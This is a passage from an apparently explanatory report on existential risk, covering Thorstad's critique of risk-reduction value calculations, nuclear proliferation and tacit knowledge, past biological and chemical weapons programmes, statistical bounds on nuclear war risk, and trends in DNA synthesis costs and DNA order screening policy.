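This makes stagnation look worse than in the original model, but it doesn't necessarily favour faster progress. New research may produce better defences, but it may also produce new weapons that then spread. A country could also strengthen its defences without new discoveries, for example by stockpiling vaccines. If access spreads only because research keeps making equipment cheaper, stopping the research would slow the spread.

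### Thorstad on cumulative and background risk

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that people alive today can do much about cumulative risk. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) starts from Bostrom's version of the expected-lives calculation, which multiplies 10^16 future lives by a 10^−8 cut in existential risk to get a value of a hundred million lives.

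The reduction applies to cumulative risk over a billion years, which makes it harder to achieve than its size suggests. For humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting ten million centuries at a constant risk r per century, (1 − r)^10,000,000 must be at least 10^−8. That requires r to be no more than about 1.8 in a million (the working paper gives 1.6). Ord estimates the risk this century at about one in six, so it would have to fall by a factor of about 90,000 and stay at that level.

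This calculation assumes the same risk in every century. If the hazard rate is already falling fast enough, a small cut in this century's risk lowers cumulative risk by almost as much. In the earlier case with an 87% chance of survival, lowering this century's risk by 10^−8 would raise the chance of lasting forever by nearly the same amount.

Thorstad's second point is that someone saved from one catastrophe may die in another. He applies it to a cost-effectiveness model of biosecurity by Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017). They imagined spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological extinction by 1% of its existing level. If humanity would otherwise last a million years with ten billion people, 10^16 years of life are at stake. The cost per year of life saved is then

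$250 billion ÷ (chance of biological extinction per century × 10^16 × 0.01).

They used three estimates of the chance of extinction. Thorstad recalculated the costs with a constant total risk from all causes, first assuming that the spending lowers biological risk in every century, and then only in this one:

| Biological extinction risk per century | Original cost per life-year | Total risk 20%, every century | Total risk 20%, this century only | Total risk 1%, this century only |
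|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 | $0.13–$0.50 | $50–$200 | $250–$1,000 | $25–$50 |
| Model 2: 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | $31–$1,600 | $12,500–$625,000 | $60,000–$3.1 million | $3,000–$150,000 |
| Model 3: 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,100 | $18–$50 | $7,100–$20,000 | $35,000–$100,000 | $1,800–$5,000 |

The $0.50 and $25 follow from his formulas, though the working paper prints $5.00 and $13.

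Thorstad uses $100 per life-year as a benchmark for the best global health charities. At a total risk of 20%, with the benefit limited to this century, biosecurity misses that benchmark in every model. Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars per life-year, so by their standards biosecurity would still be a bargain in Model 1 and close to borderline in Model 3. The three models' estimates also differ by more than the 2,000-fold increase that the two corrections produce together.

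A third correction concerns population. Thorstad cites a projection by Geruso and Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. Extinction would then destroy far fewer lives than Bostrom assumed. Wars and famines that humanity survived might reduce the number of future people by 1 to 10 percent as much as extinction would, which makes recoverable disasters matter more relative to extinction. Thorstad published a revised version of the whole argument in *Ethics* as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024).

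### What one safer century is worth

Thorstad's formula for a constant risk has a surprising consequence. Let each century that humanity survives have value v, and let the risk be r in every century. If humanity gets through this century, it gains v for this century plus the expected value of all later ones:

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r.

Now cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of getting through rises by f × r, so the gain is

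f × r × v/r = f × v.

If the risk per century is a constant r, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on r. When r is 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving it by two percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. When r is 1%, the same fractional cut adds only 0.1 percentage points, but survival is worth a hundred centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century.

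Cutting risk by a fixed number of percentage points is less valuable when risk is high. A one-point cut is worth a whole century if r is 1%, but only a twentieth of a century if r is 20%. This is why Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that pessimism about existential risk undermines the claim that reducing it has astronomical value.

The time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level and stay there, changes the answer. Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and for some centuries afterwards, and then drops permanently to 1 in 10,000. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth:

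| Further centuries of 20% risk | Value of the cut, in centuries |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| 5 | 66 |
| 20 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 0.10 |
| No end | 0.10 |

The perilous period must end soon, and the risk after it must be very low. If the risk fell only to 1% per century, rather than 0.01%, the first entry would be 2 instead of 200.

### Are the perils temporary?

Aschenbrenner and Trammell's Kuznets curve is the most developed argument for a time of perils. It explains why people might become able to destroy themselves before they are rich enough to pay for safety, and why this could happen only once. However, it relies on sensible policy and continued growth. Thorstad objects that supporters have mostly asserted the hypothesis without defending it. Technology appears to have raised existential risk so far. A long future requires this trend to reverse, but that is no evidence that it will. Aschenbrenner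 and Trammell report that Thorstad criticised the model in their earlier draft, but they believe the newer model withstands his criticism.

Spreading to other star systems might also end the perils, because a disaster in one system need not reach the others. But this takes time. If settlement is a thousand years away and the risk until then is 20% a century, humanity has only an 11% chance of getting that far. Distance offers less protection from hostile AI or a bad political system, which could travel between settlements. Locking in stable institutions might end the danger sooner, though it could itself be a catastrophe if the institutions were bad.

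A December 2025 forum post, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that one need not be confident in any of these routes. It suggests a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity, having avoided one catastrophe, survives long enough to reach it. Together these make reducing risk a hundred times less valuable, but the post argues that this hardly matters if the future could contain 10^52 people. It answers the population argument in the same way, since even a 1% chance of a very large population would dominate the expected number of lives. It also suggests that a civilisation lasting only 10,000 years might create enormous value.

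One commenter replied that this changes the case for reducing existential risk, because supporters must now believe that some technology could bring nearly all other risks down to zero, and many donors don't believe that. Another disputed the post's appeal to a possible infinite future, arguing that if a tiny chance of infinite value counts, every option has infinite expected value, so expected value can't be used to compare them.

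The post's central point does not depend on 10^52 people or infinite value. If someone gives a 1% probability to the first row of the table above, in which the perils end after this century, and 99% to a constant risk of 20%, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 2.1 centuries. This is 21 times Thorstad's figure. The cost per life-year of biosecurity, originally calculated by counting only this century's benefits, falls by the same factor. It becomes $12 to $48 in Model 1, better than Thorstad's $100 benchmark, but is still $1,700 to $4,800 in Model 3. Someone with these beliefs would therefore need to decide how likely a biological extinction is before choosing between biosecurity and global health.

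## The historical record of dangerous technologies

Sotos's model of biotechnology and Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis both assume that dangerous capabilities spread to more actors and that some of those actors will use them. The history of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons provides some evidence on both points. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Several governments have used chemical weapons, and a religious group has released both chemical and biological ones.

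### How far nuclear weapons have spread

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, US President John F. Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the weapons. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

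Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban, and his numbers were estimates of what might happen if such efforts failed. Knox and Squassoni (2021) report that the US Defense Department made a lower forecast the same year, of eight new nuclear powers, for a total of twelve. The department thought cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions and moral pressure might hold other countries back. Six countries have since joined the original four, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its weapons.

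Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Fourteen never launched one, seven launched one but stopped or failed, and ten ended up with weapons they could deliver. These figures support Pelopidas (2011), who in *Oracles of Proliferation* criticises the common assumption that history has an underlying tendency towards ever more nuclear-armed actors.

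The ability to build nuclear weapons has spread further than the weapons have. About two dozen countries keep some capacity to make them as a hedge but have not made any. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that jet engines, radar, microwave ovens and electronic computers also date from the 1940s and are now everywhere.

The main physical barrier to building nuclear weapons has been the scarcity of fissile material, but North Korea and Pakistan have shown that even countries of modest means can overcome it.

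The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) added a legal barrier. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and the nuclear powers agreed to work towards disarmament. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, notes that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

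However, countries that did not want nuclear weapons had the least reason to refuse to sign the NPT, so the members' good record may partly reflect what they already intended. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies with conflicting results and discusses whether statistics can settle the matter. Nearly every country has joined, so researchers have few non-members to compare with members.

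Countries that feel safe under another power's protection may also see less need for nuclear weapons. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined statistics with a case study of South Korea and found that security guarantees significantly reduce the inclination to acquire them. *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* describes how an ally may fear being dragged into a nuclear war if its protector seems too willing to use nuclear weapons, and may build up its own forces to gain independence. Both effects are possible because allies may differ in whether they worry about abandonment or entanglement.

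Several of these restraints are weakening. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that competition between suppliers of nuclear technology could have opened a route to the bomb if the United States and the Soviet Union had not blocked it, and that the conditions that let them do so may be eroding. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. In May, the NPT's members failed to agree on an outcome for the third review conference in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, blame disputes among a handful of states, including Iran and the United States.

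The next countries to build nuclear weapons may be American allies. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* reports growing debate about national programmes in Asia and Europe. South Korean conservatives had campaigned for the bomb for over a decade before President Yoon Suk-yeol spoke publicly in 2023 about the country's capacity to build one.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Bostrom wrote, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi had already argued against this common view in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They claimed that nuclear weapons depend partly on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully pass on in writing. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, their skills would die with them, and the weapons would have been uninvented "in an important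 (though qualified) sense." A later attempt to build them would be more like reinventing them than copying them.

In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride could not explain how they do it, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a long list of written instructions.

American scientists designed the first atomic bombs at the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By 1943, physicists already understood the basic idea, and Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, told a colleague that designing a bomb would be easy once the fissile material was available. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* recounts that the first plans for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered around 3,000. Much of the extra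 work was engineering that the physicists had not expected to be difficult.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers insisted that they still needed human judgement, even with computer programs of up to a million lines. In 1995, the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling as people retired. MacKenzie therefore thinks that a country could lose much of this knowledge by accident, particularly if a ban on nuclear tests prevented younger designers from checking their judgement against real explosions.

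The third body of evidence comes from other countries' attempts to copy the bomb. A spy at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of one design in June 1945. Soviet scientists still needed four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain took longer still, although several of its scientists had worked on the original.

This comparison is less conclusive than it looks. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so a lack of tacit knowledge does not explain all of the delay. The British scientists must have brought home some practical experience, so either the necessary skills belonged to a larger team that could not move with a few individuals, or a shortage of money and materials held Britain back. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes how much else a country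 needs, including processing plants, computing power and institutions able to manage a very large construction project.

American officials ran an experiment in the 1960s that seems to suggest the opposite. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to produce a credible design using only unclassified information. They succeeded in under three years. However, the physicists only had to design a bomb on paper, and MacKenzie and Spinardi expect tacit knowledge to matter most when people make things.

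MacKenzie accepts three limits on the argument. Anyone rebuilding the bomb would know it could be done and roughly how hard it was. Some of the relevant skills would survive in civilian nuclear power and other military work. There might also be a simpler way to make a crude weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that nothing in their research rules out someone putting together a crude device "reasonably quickly".

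Bostrom disagrees with MacKenzie and Spinardi less than their slogans suggest. He is mainly concerned with the discovery, which he expects people to make again if they forget it and then resume research, but he accepts that a vulnerability can close if technology regresses and people lose the ability to exploit it. MacKenzie and Spinardi are concerned with the capability, which can decay even if the textbooks survive. They think a gap of about two generations might be enough for the skills to disappear.

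Uninvention of this kind would make rebuilding slower but not impossible. A delay of several years could still be valuable, because other countries might notice the work and respond. American intelligence followed South Africa's small secret programme in some detail. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the idea to the whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs that supports an arsenal. He treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" that system, so disarmament becomes harder to reverse as more parts are lost.

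For a weapon that needed no special skill, like Bostrom's imagined easy nukes, the argument would offer no protection.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. By common estimates, the programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height, across dozens of sites, and spent billions of dollars over two decades. It produced weapons based on known diseases but fell well short of its more ambitious goals. In its best-known disaster, anthrax accidentally escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

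Aum Shinrikyo, a religious movement with about 10,000 members in Japan, had far less money than a superpower but much more than most terrorist groups, with assets that some estimates put as high as $1 billion. It recruited scientists and worked on biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. Its biological attacks caused no confirmed deaths, but its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. A month later, two Americans with very little money killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb.

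In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014), a specialist in weapons proliferation, offers an explanation for why so much money and scientific talent achieved so little. She argues that outsiders pay too much attention to materials, equipment and published science, and too little to how people work together. Much of the relevant knowledge belongs to teams and comes from long practice. Managers have to keep those teams together, let specialists talk to each other and give them time to fail.

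The secrecy that protects a programme from discovery may also make it less likely to succeed, because hiding its purpose from most of the staff prevents them from learning from one another. In the Soviet Union, scientists had to work around rigid divisions between institutes and political interference. Aum's leaders valued loyalty over experience and kept changing their plans.

The anthrax letters of 2001 fit the explanation but are less reassuring. Someone posted them to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, though he died before a trial could test the evidence. If the FBI was right, one person with years of relevant experience killed more people with a biological weapon than Aum did with its money and staff.

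The cases are also too few to support a general law. Large programmes have failed because of problems that a better-run programme might avoid, and cheaper equipment or AI assistance could weaken some of the barriers that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes.

Governments have had more success with chemical weapons, and have used them. Armies on both sides used poison gas in the First World War. Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988. Syria's government used it in the civil war that began in 2011, when almost every country had already accepted a treaty banning chemical weapons. The long period without nuclear war therefore does not prove that governments always refrain from using a terrible weapon once they have it. Iraq and Syria used gas against opponents who could not reply in kind, though, and a nuclear power's opponent usually can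 if it also has nuclear weapons.

### How many people want to kill everyone?

Most terrorists want something from the people who survive their attacks. The much smaller group of people who want to end humanity matters most for existential risk. Torres (2018) surveyed this group in *Who Would Destroy the World?* and found people who had expressed such a wish among apocalyptic religious groups, radical environmentalists who regard humans as a disease on the Earth, and individuals with private grievances. One of the two teenagers who carried out the 1999 Columbine school shooting had written in his journal that he wanted to kill all of mankind.

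In *Existential Terrorism*, Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman (2023) found that several violent groups had shown an interest in causing existential harm, but that their ambitions had vastly exceeded their abilities. They judged terrorists extremely unlikely to cause such harm in the near to medium term. Terrorists with modest abilities might cause it indirectly by disrupting protections against a larger danger, but only in unusual circumstances.

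These studies show that the motive exists. They don't establish how common it is, because researchers only find people who wrote down their wishes or acted on them. Some of those people would never have carried out an attack, and other people with the same motive may have kept quiet. The known cases are compatible with Bostrom's guess that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", but also with much lower figures.

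The absence of a successful attack is even weaker evidence of what would happen if the means were common. In Sotos's terms, P is the chance that an actor with the means ends civilisation in a given year. Estimating P from experience requires entity-years, each of which is one actor holding the means for one year, and there may have been hardly any. If, on a generous assumption, 100 people had each held such means for ten years without using them, those 1,000 entity-years would put P below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that P is below one in ten million would take about 30 million entity-years without an attack.

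### What eighty years without nuclear war can prove

The nuclear record is longer, but it still proves little. Countries have had nuclear weapons for a total of about 500 state-years, based on the dates in Wellerstein's *Nuclear Proliferation*, though the start dates for Israel and South Africa are uncertain. The total includes 81 years for the United States, 77 for Russia and the Soviet Union together, and 20 for North Korea. In that time, no nuclear power has fought a nuclear war with another.

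If each state-year carries the same probability p of starting such a war, the chance of 500 state-years without one is (1 − p)^500. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.6%, and lower for any higher p. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the 95% upper limit on p at roughly 3/n after n trials with no events.

With nine nuclear powers, a rate of 0.6% per state-year comes to about 5% a year for the world, and a cumulative risk of more than 99% over a century. The same 500 state-years also fit a rate of zero. The record rules out a world in which nuclear war was likely in any given decade since the Cold War began, but we cannot tell from it whether the world is very safe or war this century is almost certain.

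The calculation also wrongly assumes that state-years are independent. A crisis between Washington and Moscow endangers both at once, so the four nuclear powers of 1962 did not provide four separate tests that year. Counting only the 77 years in which at least two countries had the bomb gives an upper limit of 3.8% a year for the whole world. If neighbouring years also resemble each other, because the same leaders and policies remain in place, there are even fewer separate trials and the limit is higher.

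How much further spread raises the risk also depends on whether the danger grows with the number of nuclear powers or the number of pairs of them. If each nuclear power brings the same danger, going from nine to Kennedy's 25 would raise the hazard rate by a factor of 2.8. But wars are fought between countries, and nine countries form 36 pairs while 25 form 300. If each pair brought the same danger, the rate would rise more than eightfold. Most pairs have no reason to fight, so the risk probably depends much more on which countries get the bomb than on how many do.

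### Near misses and yearly estimates

Researchers have tried to learn more from the record by studying occasions when nuclear war seemed close. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, an officer on a Soviet submarine reportedly persuaded his captain not to use a nuclear torpedo. In 1979, someone at the US air defence command loaded a training program that made it look as if a massive attack had begun. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

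*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis and colleagues, 2014), a report from the British research institute Chatham House, lists 13 cases of near nuclear use and stresses how often individual judgement made the difference. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais examined many of the same events in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017) and thought most of them were much less dangerous than people claim. He thinks they show that safeguards and leaders' caution usually work. The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is consistent with both readings. SIPRI reports that India struck Pakistani bases that probably had nuclear roles, and that both countries then took steps to avoid escalation.

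Counting near misses alone does little to narrow the range. If there were 13 independent near misses and none led to war, the 95% upper limit on the chance of war from each is about 21%. Thirteen incidents in 77 years at 21% each comes to 3.5% a year, close to the 3.8% limit from counting only years. A longer list would hardly change the yearly limit, because more incidents without war would also lower the limit for each one. The details of each incident help only if someone can judge from them how close it came to war.

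Martin Hellman (2008), an engineer at Stanford, made such judgements explicit in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*. He counted three events in fifty years that could have set off a major crisis, or 6% a year. He assumed that a third of them would grow into something like the Cuban missile crisis, that such a crisis had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that such use had a 10% to 50% chance of becoming a full-scale war. The product is

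0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

The highest figure is 25 times the lowest, and the whole gap comes from the last two factors, for which there are no cases to count.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) instead modelled a single route to war between the United States and Russia, in which leaders mistake a false alarm for a real attack. Their range was wider still. Luisa Rodriguez (2019), a researcher in the effective altruism movement, combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters:

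| Source | Kind of war | Probability per year | Cumulative risk over a century at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit from 77 years without war | Nuclear war between nuclear powers | up to 3.8% | up to 98% |
| Hellman | Full-scale war after a crisis like Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% | 2% to 39% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war by false alarm | roughly 0.02% to 7% | 2% to over 99% |
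| Rodriguez | Any nuclear war | 1.1% | 67% |
| Rodriguez | US–Russian nuclear war | 0.38% | 32% |

The estimates cover different kinds of war, so they need not agree. A false alarm is only one way for a war to start, and Rodriguez's broadest figure includes small regional exchanges. None of them is an estimate of existential risk, which also depends on the chance that humanity would not recover. The top of Barrett and colleagues' range, 7% a year, looks too high given the record, because at that rate the chance of getting through 77 years without such a war would be only about 0.4%. That comparison assumes a constant rate, however, and the danger may have changed considerably since the Cold War.

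### The limit on natural extinction risk

A long enough record without a catastrophe can tightly limit how high the risk could be. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates such a limit for natural extinction from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be below one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would be 10%. The paper concludes that the true rate is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second. The genus *Homo* is about ten times older than our species, and its survival gives the limit of 1 in 870,000 a year that Aschenbrenner and Trammell cite.

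This limit covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, natural diseases and dangers nobody has thought of yet, provided they have threatened people throughout that time. At 1 in 870,000 a year, the cumulative risk over a century is about 0.01%.

Humanity's 200,000-year survival record can't be used to limit estimates of extinction risk from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced AI, because nearly all of those years passed without them. Surviving 81 years with nuclear weapons gives a 95% upper limit of about 3.6% a year on the risk of extinction from their use, roughly 2,400 times higher than the limit on natural risks from the same calculation over 200,000 years. For a technology that has existed for one year, the limit is 95% a year, which is too high to be useful. New technology can also change an old danger. Air travel, for instance, might make a natural disease spread further than it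 could have in the past, although modern medicine has the opposite effect.

Another possible problem with all these limits is that only survivors look back. However high the risk was, no historian could find human extinction in the records. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called this effect the "anthropic shadow". Suppose a certain disaster has a 50% chance of happening in some period, and leaves survivors only one time in ten. Only about 9% of the possible worlds that still had people would have the disaster in their past. Survivors who took that 9% as the true rate would underestimate the danger more than fivefold.

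Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that it creates no such bias, because the existence of anyone to look back is itself evidence of low risk. For example, two theories might seem equally likely at first, with one putting the risk of extinction at 0.1% a year and the other at 5%. Humanity would have a 93% chance of surviving 77 years under the first theory and a 2% chance under the second. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the probability of the second theory falls from 50% to about 2% after those 77 years. It stays at 50% if survival is disregarded on the grounds that no one could have observed anything else.

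Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of the effect and found that it was unlikely to change their limits much. They also checked their result against evidence that depends less on human survival, such as how long other mammal species have typically lasted, since humans can survive another species' extinction and study it.

The anthropic shadow is probably small for nuclear war, whoever is right about the theory. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors who knew that one had happened, so the absence of one from the record is evidence about the risk. The bigger weakness of the nuclear record is that it is short. The chance of getting through the past 77 years without a nuclear war would have been 98% at Hellman's lowest rate and 68% at his highest.

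## Measured costs and controlled trials of access to dangerous capability

Engineered pathogens and advanced AI have too short a history to show how risky they are, so researchers have measured how fast the means to misuse them are spreading. They track the price of DNA and AI systems, the delay before anyone can download a model as good as the best private ones, and how much such models help beginners in a laboratory.

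A fall in price leads to more harm only through several steps. More people must get the tool, more of them must succeed in making something dangerous with it, and what they make must get past society's defences. Any of these steps can fail:

| Step | What researchers have measured | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The price falls | Price per letter of DNA; price of running an AI model | Sellers raise prices or go bankrupt |
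| More people have access | Rules on DNA orders; delay before open AI models catch up | Suppliers refuse orders; companies keep models private |
| More people can succeed | Planning studies, knowledge tests, laboratory trials | Users lack skill or get bad advice |
| More harm is done | A few historical attacks | Vaccines, early detection, protective equipment |

In Sotos's formula, the first three steps help determine the number of capable actors. Most of the data concern the first step, which is the furthest from any harm.

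### The price of reading and writing DNA

Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing, or reading, DNA at the centres it funds. The cost of a human-sized genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $500 in May 2022. The steepest fall came in 2008, when the centres switched to a new generation of machines. *Genome Sequencing Costs*, DataHub's copy of the institute's data, lists a cost of around $3 million that January and around $750,000 later in the year. As of May 2026, the official series still ended in 2022, according to Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2026).

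These are costs at large, efficient centres. They include labour and the cost of machines, spread over three years, but leave out quality control and most of the analysis. The costs since 2008 apply only when scientists already have a reference genome to compare the results with, so sequencing an organism without one would cost more.

Reading DNA does not create anything. The price of synthesis, or writing DNA, has more bearing on who could make a pathogen, and it has fallen much more slowly. Carlson (2022), who began collecting these prices in 2000, gives the following figures in US dollars per base, or letter of DNA:

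| Year | Sequencing | Short synthetic strands | Whole synthetic genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 4.00 |
| 2006 | 0.00075 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 2009 | 0.000008 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 2014 | 0.0000016 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Between 2003 and 2009, the price of DNA sequencing fell more than 6,000-fold, while the price of a synthetic gene fell about tenfold and the price of short DNA strands roughly halved. *DNA storage* describes a chemical obstacle to writing long strands. Even if each added letter attaches correctly 99% of the time, only 13% of strands reach 200 letters intact.

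The price of synthetic genes has fallen more slowly since about 2014. Carlson lists two or three cents per base for 2016 and 2017, but other published prices are higher. *A Method for Multiplex Gene Synthesis Employing Error Correction Based on Expression* used 20 cents in 2015. *DNA storage* cites a 2024 market report that put the price at about nine cents, and *Emerging biotech atlas part two*, from the European think tank CFG, gives a range of 10 to 30 euro cents. If the nine cents is comparable with Carlson's 15 cents for 2014, the price fell over that decade at a rate that would halve it in about 14 years, whereas it had halved every 2.3 years between 2003 and 2014.

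Suppliers can now make short DNA strands much more cheaply on arrays, which produce many tiny batches at once. Carlson's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025) puts their price between $0.00001 and $0.001 per base. Someone still has to assemble the strands into genes.

Carlson also warns against treating price as a measure of technical progress. Companies have often sold DNA for less than it cost them to make and then gone bankrupt, so prices could rise when competitors disappear. He gathered many of the figures by phoning people in the industry.

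His account offers rough evidence about access. As far as he could tell, the total value of the synthesis industry had hardly grown in ten years, although the price per base kept falling. Customers must therefore have been ordering more DNA, roughly in proportion to the fall in price. That increase could equally have come from new buyers or from the same laboratories ordering more.

### Who can order synthetic DNA

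Fewer people can get cheap DNA if suppliers check who is ordering it. A supplier that screens orders compares each one with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that his synthesis company and many others do this, but that the arrangement depends on trust. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win customers from those that don't.

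The US government first issued guidance on nucleic acid synthesis screening in 2010, as a voluntary "best practice", according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024, it made federal funding for life-science research conditional on buying synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen. A year later, a new executive order required agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

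The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 bases, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. New ones must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years.

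Under the 2024 rules, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test them by imitating people trying to get dangerous orders through. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but NIST's work depends on funding that the government has not guaranteed.

The largest gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that also serve customers covered by the policy may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to. Scientists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, welcomed the policy but pointed out other weaknesses. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall noted that many synthesisers are already in use and that the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. She added that scientists can alter DNA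 in many ways without ordering it from a supplier.

Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. The Senate version would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by all gene synthesis providers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that an American law may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to American customers, and describes parallel efforts in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand.

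*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80% of suppliers screened, and 90% of those caught every dangerous order. A dangerous order sent to a random supplier would then have a 72% chance of being caught. With two such orders, there would be a 48% chance that at least one got through, but a 92% chance that at least one was caught. Reporting is therefore important, because a failed attempt can then serve as a warning.

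However, an attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen could order from one of them instead of choosing at random. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

### The price of a fixed level of AI performance

AI companies usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that the price per token of models that reach a fixed score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. But newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes more tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold and the model uses five times as many tokens, the price of the task only halves.

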